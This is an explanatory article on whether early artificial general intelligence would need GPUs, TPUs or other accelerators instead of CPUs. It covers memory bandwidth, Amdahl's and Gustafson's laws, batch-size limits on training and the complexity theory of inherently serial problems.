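# Would early artificial general intelligence need specialised parallel hardware? Processors, computing costs and deployment

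## What the question means: processors, parallel work and the first general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. Researchers disagree about what hardware the first AGI systems will need. Most large AI models now run on chips that do thousands of identical calculations at once, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). Almost all other software runs on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in laptops, phones and servers, and most CPUs use one of two instruction sets, x86 or ARM. If an early AGI could run on CPUs alone, far more people could run one, and governments would learn less from tracking who buys specialised chips.

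Estimates of how much hardware AGI would need differ widely. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 is enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. Today's leading models run in data centres. McHugh-Johnson (2024), in *Ask a Techspert*, describes Google's as warehouse-style buildings with racks of the company's own AI chips, and Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that a large language model now needs several chips just to run. Some of this gap is real disagreement, but some comes from comparing different things. Byrnes's estimate covers running, not creating, a system that people have already spent years making efficient. His gaming PC also contains a GPU, an Nvidia RTX 4090, so his argument that AGI needs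 little hardware doesn't imply that it needs no parallel hardware.

### One multiplication on three chips

A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and processes an input by multiplying it by one matrix, or grid, of weights after another. *How to Scale Your Model*, a Google DeepMind textbook (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), treats a deep learning model as in effect a pile of matrix multiplications.

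A small matrix multiplication shows how parallel work differs from serial work. The input has two rows of three numbers, and the grid of weights has three rows and three columns. To get one output number, you multiply an input row by a column of weights, pair by pair, and add up the products. If the row is 2, 1, 3 and the column is 4, 0, 5, the output is 8 + 0 + 15 = 23. There are six outputs, each needing three multiplications and three additions to a running total, so the whole job takes 36 operations. An operation on decimal numbers is called a FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). No output depends on any other, so a machine can compute them in any order or all at once, which makes this parallel work. But if the network then multiplies the result by a second grid, that step has to wait for the first, which makes the two steps serial work.

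A CPU core works through the job as a sequence of instructions: load a number, load a weight, multiply, add, move on. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes a CPU as going to memory and back for every calculation, which is a simplification. CPUs keep recent data in caches, small fast memories on the chip, and have vector units that apply one instruction to several numbers at once. Mississippi State University's *Parallel Computing Theory* calculates that a 16-core CPU whose vector units hold eight numbers each can perform 128 operations at once, and that a plain serial program uses less than 1% of this capacity. CPUs are therefore modestly parallel, but much of their design is meant to finish a single unpredictable sequence of instructions quickly, for instance by guessing which way the program will branch.

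GPUs were first built to help draw 3D scenes, where each patch of an image can be computed independently. Nowotny (2016) recounts in *How computers could mimic brains* that manufacturers later adapted the chips to run any work that splits up in the same way. For the small multiplication, a GPU can give each of the six outputs its own thread, and all six threads do the same multiply-and-add at once on different data. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, so this example would leave 26 places idle, and a GPU is only worth using on much bigger grids. When one group is waiting for memory, the chip switches to another. Branching slows a GPU because, when threads in a group take different paths, it runs the paths one after another while the remaining threads wait.

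Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) goes further in the same direction. In a small example, nine cells form a square and each holds one weight, with 4, 0 and 5 down the first column. The input numbers 2, 1 and 3 enter from the side, one to each row. The top cell computes 2 × 4 and passes 8 down, the middle cell adds 1 × 0, the bottom cell adds 3 × 5, and 23 comes out. The second input row follows just behind. Nothing goes back to memory during the multiplication. Real TPUs have grids of 128 by 128 or 256 by 256 cells and can do little besides multiply matrices. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* advises customers against using them for programs that branch frequently or need high precision. "Accelerator" covers both TPUs and the GPUs that companies use for AI.

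### Where the silicon and the energy go

In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a January talk at Stanford, the computer architect John Hennessy (2026) put figures on the difference by breaking down the area of a core from Intel's Skylake family of CPUs and that of Google's second TPU.

| Share of area | Skylake CPU core | TPU v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 21% | 39% |
| Control | 30% | 2% |
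| Cache or other on-chip memory | 33% | 44% |
| Memory management | 12% | – |
| Interfaces | – | 15% |
| Other | 4% | – |

Reducing control from 30% to 2% of the area less than doubles the share left for arithmetic, so area alone cannot explain a large gap in speed.

Energy use explains more. In the figures that Hennessy takes from the engineer Mark Horowitz, adding two 8-bit numbers uses 0.03 picojoules and multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers uses 1.1. Controlling one instruction in a modern CPU takes 20 to 40 picojoules, and an access to main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600. The figures are about a decade old, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute values. A CPU that issues one instruction for one small addition uses roughly a thousand times as much energy to control the instruction as to do the addition. Vector units spread that overhead across several numbers, and a TPU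 spreads it across thousands. Austin and colleagues describe a TPU in which a single control core directs 2,048 arithmetic units and four multiplication grids. One memory access brings in several numbers, but any chip, accelerator or not, will still spend most of its energy on fetching if it uses each weight only once before discarding it.

Energy matters this much because heat limits what a chip can do. Until about 2005, manufacturers kept raising clock speeds, and ordinary programs got faster without being changed. Then, as Mississippi State University explains, higher clock speeds began to produce more heat than normal packaging could remove. Core counts kept growing but single-thread speed levelled off, so nobody sells one extremely fast serial core as an alternative to a parallel chip.

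### Training, inference and the cost of reading memory

Training fits the parameters to data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each round to improve the predictions. The text already exists, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens at once. Inference, which means running the finished model, has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole input at once, which Ma and Patterson liken to training. In decode, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

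Decode is slow because of memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its main memory each second. To produce one token, an ordinary model has to read all its parameters. Austin and colleagues take a model with 200 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 400 gigabytes, spread over 32 fourth-generation TPUs. Each chip reads about 1,230 gigabytes per second, so one pass takes 10 milliseconds. The same model would fit easily on a server with two Intel CPUs and two terabytes of memory, for which Venieri, Madella and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing*, measured 409 gigabytes per second. At that speed, each token would take about a second and a thousand-token answer over a quarter of an hour. Much of the difference comes from comparing 32 chips with one server, but a single TPU still reads three times as fast as the whole server.

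Quantisation reduces the amount of data to be read by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Using one byte instead of two would halve the reading time. A mixture-of-experts model also reduces the amount, because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

The other remedy is to do more work with each read. A batch is the set of examples or users' requests that a chip processes together, and one reading of the weights serves all of them. Austin and colleagues measure this with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations performed per byte moved. Multiplying B rows of D numbers by a grid of D by F weights takes 2BDF operations and, at two bytes per number, moves 2BD + 2DF + 2BF bytes. In the small example, that is 36 operations for 42 bytes, or 0.86. When B is small compared with D and F, as it usually is in a large model, the ratio is almost exactly B. A TPU v5e can perform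 240 operations in the time it needs to read one byte, so it needs about 240 tokens in the batch to stay busy; for Nvidia's H100 GPU the figure is close to 300. Training and prefill easily process this many tokens at once. Decoding for a single user has a batch of one, which uses well under 1% of the accelerator's arithmetic capacity. Batching users together lets them share each reading of the weights, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, which the chip must reread at every step however large the batch.

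### Why x86 against ARM is the smaller question

An instruction set is the set of commands a processor can execute. The same program can be translated into either x86 or ARM instructions, and the choice is a poor guide to the chip's speed. In *ISA Wars*, Blem, Menon and colleagues (2015) ran 26 workloads on seven machines with x86, ARM and MIPS processors (MIPS is an older rival). They traced large differences in performance to the design of the individual chips and concluded that no instruction set was inherently more efficient. But the study is old, and its programs barely used vector units, on which AI depends heavily.

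Venieri and colleagues ran a more relevant test, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on Intel's x86 server and Nvidia's ARM-based Grace. With all cores in use, Intel processed 489 tokens of input per second and Grace 587. When generating output (decode) with 64 cores each, Grace produced 50.9 tokens per second and Intel 14.0. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to Grace's higher memory bandwidth. Bandwidth can't explain everything, since a Chinese processor with a third instruction set, RISC-V, generated 17.4 tokens per second with about a quarter of the Intel server's bandwidth. Still, a manufacturer can change bandwidth, vector width and memory layout without changing the instruction set.

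The gap between CPUs and accelerators is wider when arithmetic limits speed than when memory does. Lin, Wu and Chow (2026), in *DualPace*, cite measurements in which an Intel server CPU reached 4 to 11% of an H100's speed when arithmetic was the limit and 15 to 35% when memory was. A CPU may therefore be only three to seven times slower in decode, about the same as the spread between Intel and Grace, but more like nine to 25 times slower in training and prefill. Lin and colleagues also compared a 12-core Intel CPU with an RTX 4090. The CPU could be nearly a hundred times slower at the multiplications they tested when it used its vector units, but was about ten times slower when it used AMX, a small matrix multiplier that Intel now builds into some x86 processors. The two kinds of chip are therefore not fully distinct, since a recent server CPU may already contain a small accelerator.

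### What it would mean to "require" an accelerator

In principle, no program requires specialised parallel hardware, because any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time. On real machines, limits on memory and time matter a great deal. Byrnes discusses a remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes objects that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed, and that the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge afresh each time.

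In a stricter sense, a system needs specialised parallel hardware if it can't run at a useful speed without accelerators. What speed is useful depends on the task. A second per token is far too slow for conversation but might be tolerable for a research problem left running over a weekend. In training, a tenfold or twentyfold slowdown would stretch a run of several months to several years or more, unless the developer could add enough machines to compensate.

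Price matters too, as McHugh-Johnson's account of why Google built TPUs illustrates. The company already had speech recognition that worked on off-the-shelf machines, but it calculated that if every user talked to it for three minutes a day, it would have to double the number of computers in its data centres. Google's existing hardware could do the job, but not for everybody at a cost the company was willing to bear. An AGI could easily be in the same position.

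### Which systems, and which part of the work

"Early" AGI means the first systems that qualify, before years of work on making them cheaper to run. Byrnes's estimate is for about three years after the method becomes widely known, and he sets a higher bar than usual, an AI that can do science as well as John von Neumann. He doubts the objection that the very first AGIs will barely run on the largest cluster available. Far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, he argues, so a startup or a university group might find a much better algorithm and bring it to human level on whatever machines it had. That is possible but requires a new kind of algorithm, whereas the objection holds if developers simply carry on as they do now.

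Training and running an AI also need separate answers. A developer could train a model on thousands of accelerators and then compress it until a CPU server could run it tolerably. A third job is hosting the environment in which the AI acts. During training, this may be a game, a physics model or a software sandbox that scores each attempt. After training, an agent (a model that works in steps and calls tools) still needs somewhere to run its browser and code. Such programs tend to branch constantly and access memory irregularly, and Mississippi State University lists this kind of work as a poor fit for GPUs. There are exceptions, such as a physics model that moves thousands of identical robots in step. Accelerators also work alongside CPUs. In the systems that Austin and colleagues describe, every tray of four TPUs is connected to a CPU host.

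## Theory: how much faster work gets when it is split across processors

If thinking is mostly serial work, extra processors will do little for AI. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, a blog post named after "human-equivalent processing power", makes this point with Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from splitting a job across processors. The post argues that intelligence is mostly parallel, because the brain seems to match a vast number of patterns at once, a chess program can explore many lines of play side by side, and much of the statistics in AI comes from scientific computing, which was already moving to GPUs. It concludes that the hardware for AI is basically here and only the software is missing. Its examples are fair reasons to expect a large parallel share, but the post never estimates that share, and the speedup under Amdahl's law is very sensitive to it.

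### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, argued against machines with many processors. He observed that for about ten years, about 40% of the instructions in working programs had gone on managing data, which seemed to be sequential work. A dedicated machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that extra processors could never raise the speed more than five to seven times.

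His paper contains no equation, but the formula is easy to derive. Suppose a job takes one hour on one processor, and a share s of that hour is serial. With N processors the serial part still takes s hours, while the rest, if it divides perfectly, takes (1 − s)/N. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the one-hour job is serial, that part takes three minutes. A thousand processors cut the other 57 minutes to 3.4 seconds, so the whole job takes three minutes and 3.4 seconds, which is 19.6 times faster. Adding processors cannot shorten the serial part, so the speedup never exceeds 20. The first hundred processors give a speedup of 16.8, and the next nine hundred add less than three. For 1,000 processors to give a 500-fold speedup, the serial share would have to be about 0.1%. The formula also overstates the speedup because it leaves out the time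 processors spend coordinating, which Mississippi State University notes can grow with the number of processors.

Amdahl preferred making a single processor faster to splitting work across several. By his figures, doubling the hardware in one machine would quadruple its performance, whereas two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware for 1.8 times the performance. The option of a faster single processor largely disappeared when single-thread speeds levelled off around 2005.

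### Gustafson's reply

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported that three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors. Gustafson put their serial share at 0.4 to 0.8%, so the results seemed to contradict Amdahl's formula, which allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200 for such programs. Newspapers suggested that Sandia had disproved a basic law of computing, according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988).

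Gustafson explained that people rarely run the same problem on a bigger machine. They use a finer grid or simulate more time steps, choosing a size that still finishes in a reasonable time. Serial work such as loading the program stays roughly constant, while the parallel work grows with the machine. His formula therefore starts from the run on the parallel machine. If a run on N processors takes an hour and a share s′ of that hour is serial, one processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N hours for the same work. With 5% serial time and 1,000 processors, that is about 950 hours, so the speedup is about 950.

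The speedups of 19.6 and 950 are consistent because the 5% means something different in each case. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson defines the serial share by the time on the parallel machine. On a single processor, those three serial minutes would be only about 0.005% of a 950-hour job, and putting 0.005% into Amdahl's formula also gives about 950. Which figure applies in practice depends on whether the parallel part of the job grows with the machine.

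When developers train larger models, the workload grows with the number of processors. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, trained on eight GPUs for 12 hours, while Llama 3.1 405B trained on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. Developers used the extra chips to train models with more parameters on more text, so Gustafson's law, which assumes that the workload grows with the number of processors, is a better guide than Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed workload. Gustafson's law also fits a company that adds chips to serve more users at once.

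Amdahl's law applies to answering one user sooner, because the answer is the same however many chips work on it. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this by giving teams of one to five AI agents 20 programming subtasks to complete. Larger teams finished considerably faster when 18 of the subtasks were independent, but extra agents brought almost no gain when 16 depended on one another. For five agents, Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to about 3.6 times in the first case and 1.2 times in the second. The teams generally stayed below these limits, even though the researchers had assigned the subtasks in advance to keep coordination simple.

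Training a given model by a given date is also a fixed-size job, the case Amdahl's law describes. This matters for CPUs because a developer who replaced each accelerator with a dozen slower CPUs would be splitting the same job into many more pieces.

### Splitting one training run

A network's grids of weights form a sequence of layers, and developers combine four ways of dividing the work:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text. The groups must pool their results before every change to the parameters.
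- In pipeline parallelism, each group holds different layers and passes its output to the next group.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix multiplication. They have to combine partial results after every one or two multiplications, which makes this the most talkative method.
- In expert parallelism, which only works for mixture-of-experts models, different chips hold different experts, the blocks of parameters that such a model chooses among.

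Falcon-180B, for example, was split 64 ways by data, eight by layers and eight within each matrix, for 4,096 GPUs in all.

Each way of splitting the work has a drawback. If eight groups of chips form a pipeline and the whole batch goes through in one piece, seven of them are idle at any moment. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces the idle time to 18%, and better schedules can nearly eliminate it. But smaller pieces lower each chip's arithmetic intensity.

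*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), the paper behind Epoch AI's article, finds that when a cluster grows but the job stays the same, each chip has to exchange more data relative to the arithmetic it does. At first bandwidth is the limit, and extra chips still increase the speed, but by less and less. In a typical case, eight times as many chips give about four times the speed. Later the limit is latency, the fixed delay before any message or calculation can finish, and extra chips no longer increase the speed.

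### The critical batch size

In each training step, the chips use a batch of text to estimate the gradient, which indicates how to adjust every parameter. Each step depends on the parameters from the previous one, so the steps must run one after another, but the examples within a batch can be processed at the same time. A larger batch makes the gradient estimate less noisy, so the training algorithm can make larger adjustments and take fewer steps.

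This works only up to a point. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes the critical batch size as the largest at which doubling the batch still roughly halves the number of steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a 2018 approximation in which a step at the critical batch size makes half as much progress as a step with an infinitely large batch, and a step at nine times the critical size makes 90% as much. So nine times as many chips would finish the run only 1.8 times as fast, and would use five times as much text.

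The critical batch size was uncertain for years, because measuring it directly meant repeating whole training runs. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it with less computation. They took saved copies of the Allen Institute's OLMo models from different points in training, continued each one with several batch sizes for two billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did not worsen the model's predictions. This size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The curves looked similar for models with one billion and seven billion parameters. The exact critical size depends on how much worsening is allowed, a threshold the researchers admit they set arbitrarily. By starting with small batches and doubling the size twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better result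 with 43% fewer steps. They also found that the usual shortcut, estimating the critical size from the noise in the gradient, gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

The limit also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) compared the standard optimiser, AdamW, with Muon and SOAP, two newer ones that treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. They found that AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP stayed efficient at up to 100 million tokens per batch. The 100-million-token runs used a model with 30 billion parameters. A 72-billion-parameter model did better with Muon and 50-million-token batches than with AdamW and 25-million-token batches.

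How fast the batch can grow with the training run matters more than its size today. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, made 1,800 training runs and found that the batch size that gives the best final model grows in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.52. With a hundred times as many tokens, that batch would be about 11 times larger, and the run would still need about nine times as many steps. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes this batch size from the critical size, but Epoch AI cites a 2024 measurement of the critical size with a similar exponent, 0.47. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the trade-off between steps and batch size shifts with the number of tokens and hardly at all with the size of the model. The serial part of training therefore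 grows as runs get bigger, though much more slowly than the parallel part, whereas Gustafson's law assumes that the serial part stays fixed.

### How short a training step can be

If the steps must follow one another, the run can't be shorter than the number of steps multiplied by the shortest possible step. Epoch AI uses this to calculate a "latency wall". Its example model has 120 layers with two matrix multiplications in each, and every step goes through the layers forwards and then backwards, which makes 480 multiplications in sequence. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, however small a piece of the matrix each chip holds. About half of that time is for starting the calculation on the chip and half is for communication. A step therefore takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.

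About 1.8 billion such steps fit into three months. With four million tokens in each batch, the model can train on about 7,000 trillion tokens. A widely used rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and no cluster of any size could do more in three months.

Efficiency falls long before that. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of Nvidia's H100 GPU, training runs reach an efficiency limit at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a model of around 15 trillion parameters. Beyond that limit, chips spend so much time moving data that they run at less than 80% of the speed a single GPU can sustain. The simulations assume a three-month run and GPUs that never fail, and they let batch size and depth grow slowly with the model. The largest known run as of late 2024 had used about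 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI expected developers to reach the limit in about three years at the growth rate of the time. There might be enough electricity for a run that large, since Epoch's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data-centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

These figures are very uncertain. Both limits depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so a batch ten times larger raises them a hundredfold. The newer measurements of batch size therefore change the limits substantially. The table uses those measurements in the same formula and keeps everything else the same.

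| Batch size in tokens | Chips become inefficient | Latency wall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million (Epoch AI) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 17 million (Merrill and colleagues) | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4 × 10³² FLOP |
| 100 million (Khona and colleagues) | 1 × 10³¹ FLOP | 1 × 10³⁴ FLOP |

The lower rows are rough because they extrapolate from small models to enormous ones. Khona and colleagues' comparisons go up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times below even the first limit. But they suggest that Epoch's baseline was too pessimistic, and Epoch had named faster growth in batch size as the most likely way past the wall. When Epoch put the 2024 exponent of 0.47 into its full model, the efficiency limit rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

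Mixture-of-experts models probably help less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left open whether such models could use much larger batches, and calculated that, to help, the batch would have to grow faster than the square root of the model's sparsity (64 if one expert in 64 is active). Tian and colleagues found that a model with one expert in 64 active trains best with a batch only about 1.4 times as large as that of a model that uses all its parameters, far below the eightfold increase that the square root implies. Their models were small, and again they measured the best batch, not the critical one.

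Developers of the first AGI would probably run out of money before they reached the latency wall. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars, and the wall in Epoch's baseline is at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, 20 times as much computation.

### What the limits mean for the choice of chip

CPUs don't become competitive just because adding accelerators stops helping beyond a certain number. The latency wall depends on the batch size, the number of layers, the length of the run and the delay at each multiplication, but not on the chip's arithmetic speed, so CPUs would raise it only if they had shorter delays. The serial part of training doesn't suit CPUs especially well either. The 480 multiplications must happen in order, but each consists of a huge number of independent operations, which is the work that accelerators do best.

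A cluster built from CPUs would also need many more processors. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would take about 2.6 million H100s working at full speed. Based on Lin and colleagues' figures for work limited by arithmetic, the same run would take roughly 23 to 65 million server CPUs, all of which would have to stay synchronised.

One result somewhat favours slower chips. Epoch AI found that the H100 becomes inefficient at a slightly smaller scale than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and network connections. By the same logic, a slow chip with a good network connection would stay fully occupied in a larger cluster. That is an advantage if you already own the chips and they would otherwise stand idle, but it doesn't make up for a tenfold difference in speed if you have to buy them.

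Amdahl's law alone can't settle the choice of hardware because, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) objects, it assumes identical processors, while real systems mix several kinds. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) applies the same reasoning to specialised hardware: if a specialised chip can handle 90% of a program's running time, the program can become at most ten times faster, and another processor has to do the rest. Moving the rest onto the specialised chip may not help. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Amdahl Limits On AI*, Russell Klein of Siemens EDA explains that a multiplier on an accelerator is no faster than one in a CPU, and that the gain comes entirely from doing many multiplications at once. He expects that moving a serial algorithm off the CPU would probably make it slower.

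The parallel share of today's AI is also large partly because of the hardware. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* argues that researchers have in effect designed their algorithms around GPUs, and that the Transformer succeeded in part because it consists largely of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. An AGI developed from current methods would also have a large parallel share, but one built on a different algorithm might not, particularly if some of the problems it has to solve can't be parallelised at all.

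## Theory: problems that must be solved step by step

Some problems may not be solvable faster on parallel hardware, whatever algorithm people use. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that this is true of many of the tasks people want AI to do, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems. They say that progress on these tasks needs more sequential steps, and that adding parallel computation isn't enough. They illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle you can fill in many blanks independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles together may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

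If they are right, an AGI will spend much of its time on long chains of dependent steps. Whether a CPU would suit that work depends on how much computation each step contains.

### What "inherently serial" means

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the work grows with the length of the input, N. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of N, such as N² or N³. The class NC contains the problems that many processors working together can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of N, using a number of processors that grows at most polynomially. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so an NC algorithm might need 20 steps, or 400 if the number grows with the logarithm squared.

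TC0, a smaller class inside NC, contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input gets. The circuit can grow wider, but again only polynomially. Without this limit on width, depth would hardly matter, because an exponentially wide circuit could store the answer to every possible input.

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in the class NC, which they call TC, and inherently serial if it is not. They apply this distinction mainly to problems in P, because for harder problems the amount of computation is usually a bigger obstacle than the order in which it must be done.

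One of their examples is Rule 110, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that changes according to a fixed rule. Each cell is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1, in which case it becomes 0. With zeros beyond both ends, six cells develop like this:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000001 |
| 1 | 000011 |
| 2 | 000111 |
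| 3 | 001101 |
| 4 | 011111 |
| 5 | 110001 |

Six processors could update the six cells of a row at once. But you work out each row from the one before it, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. There is good reason to doubt that one exists. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, so a method for jumping to row one million would also let people skip most of the steps in other programs. Theorists call a problem P-complete if every problem in P translates into it in this way. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would put all of P inside NC.

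Other chains look serial but can be worked out largely in parallel. Suppose someone shuffles five cups a thousand times and you have a record of every shuffle. Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle. To find where the cups end up, 500 people could each combine one pair of shuffles, 250 people could combine the results, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for a thousand shuffles and 20 for a million. Liu and colleagues describe this problem as serial only in a weaker, logarithmic sense.

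### From billiard balls to mathematics questions

In a plain-language companion to the paper, Liu and colleagues compare one ball bouncing in a box with five. A formula gives the position of the single ball at any later time. With five balls, two of them may collide at step 47 only because of an earlier collision, so a simulator has to work through the collisions in order. Physicists showed decades ago that colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation, so predicting their motion exactly is as serial as running a program. Video prediction has the same problem when objects go out of view, because a model that keeps no record of a hidden ball has to recompute its motion from the last moment it was visible.

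Sequential decisions have a similar structure. An agent can't know what reward its tenth action will bring until it has worked out where the first nine lead. Running a thousand attempts in parallel gives a more accurate average but doesn't shorten any one attempt.

The case that mathematics must be solved step by step is weaker. Solving a school word problem involves calculating quantities from earlier ones, and Liu and colleagues point out that this resembles evaluating a circuit gate by gate, which is P-complete. The resemblance doesn't prove that word problems are inherently serial, and a school problem has only a handful of steps. Liu and colleagues present seriality in mathematical question answering as a hypothesis, and for harder mathematics they mostly extrapolate.

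They collect several experiments in which serial computation helped, but ran none themselves. On four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. In a simulated humanoid task, a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues also find that longer runs and repeated attempts have different effects. Agents' overall success rates rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens they may use in sequence, so each equal gain requires multiplying the length of the run by the same factor. These results show that extra serial steps are useful, but not that the tasks require them.

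### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer with 96 layers takes 96 steps to choose its next token, one per layer, whether the question is easy or hard. Earlier theorists proved that a single pass can solve only problems in TC0. This limit applies as problems grow without bound, so 96 layers might still be enough to track a million cup shuffles, which need only 20 rounds. But if TC0 is as restricted as theorists suspect, no transformer can track unlimited shuffles in one pass. It also seems very unlikely that 96 steps would be enough to work through a million rows of Rule 110.

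A transformer can perform more sequential steps by writing out intermediate reasoning, known as chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a result from the last layer can feed back into the first. Liu and colleagues calculate that a 96-layer model takes 3,145,728 steps to write 32,768 tokens. In training, where the model processes every position at once, a forward pass over the same amount of text takes 96 steps. A transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can in principle solve any problem in P, but training may not find the weights that do so.

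Older recurrent networks could reach this depth without writing anything down. They carried an internal state from token to token, so a 96-layer recurrent network reading a text of n tokens took 96n steps. Developers replaced them with transformers largely to avoid that wait. Newer state-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a state, but they update it linearly, so a chip can compute many positions together. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that the main versions have the same limit as a single transformer pass. So far, the architectures that train quickly in parallel have done little serial work per pass.

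Diffusion models seem at first to be an exception. They start with random noise and remove some of it at each of perhaps several hundred steps, until an image or a text is left. Liu and colleagues prove that the extra steps add less than they appear to:

1. As the number of steps rises, the model's output quickly approaches the distribution it is meant to reproduce, so a fixed number of steps gets close enough.
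2. A fixed number of passes through a network of fixed depth is still a computation of fixed depth.
3. Running many copies with different random numbers and taking a majority vote removes the remaining chance of error, and the copies can run side by side.

Any problem that such a model solves reliably must therefore be in TC0. This fits some earlier observations. For example, image quality stops improving after about 300 steps, and one diffusion language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. But the proof assumes a well-trained model and an answer whose complexity stays fixed as the problem grows. It doesn't cover a diffusion model that writes out more reasoning for harder problems, the kind that would matter most for AGI.

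### How far the argument holds

The framework assumes that P and NC are different. Nearly all theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it, and other widely held beliefs in complexity theory were refuted in 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem with n variables, takes at least 2 to the power cn steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. Bill Gasarch adds in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the same blog, that two other widely held hardness assumptions were refuted in the same month.

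None of this bears directly on P and NC, and the refutations were narrow. Another of the assumptions concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The best method took about N² steps, and Anthropic reduced this to N to the power 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that saves about 1% of the steps. If P equalled NC, a parallel machine could cut a million steps to perhaps a few hundred for every problem in P, which would be a far bigger surprise. AI also confirmed some beliefs about hardness during the year. It proved the Unique Games Conjecture and an algebraic counterpart to the claim that P differs from NP; Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the second proof.

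Individual problems can still turn out to be easier to parallelise than they looked. In bipartite matching, the task is to pair everyone in two groups with a willing partner from the other group. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reports that five researchers have found a fast parallel method, settling a question open since the 1980s. Earlier fast parallel methods needed random numbers and could occasionally fail.

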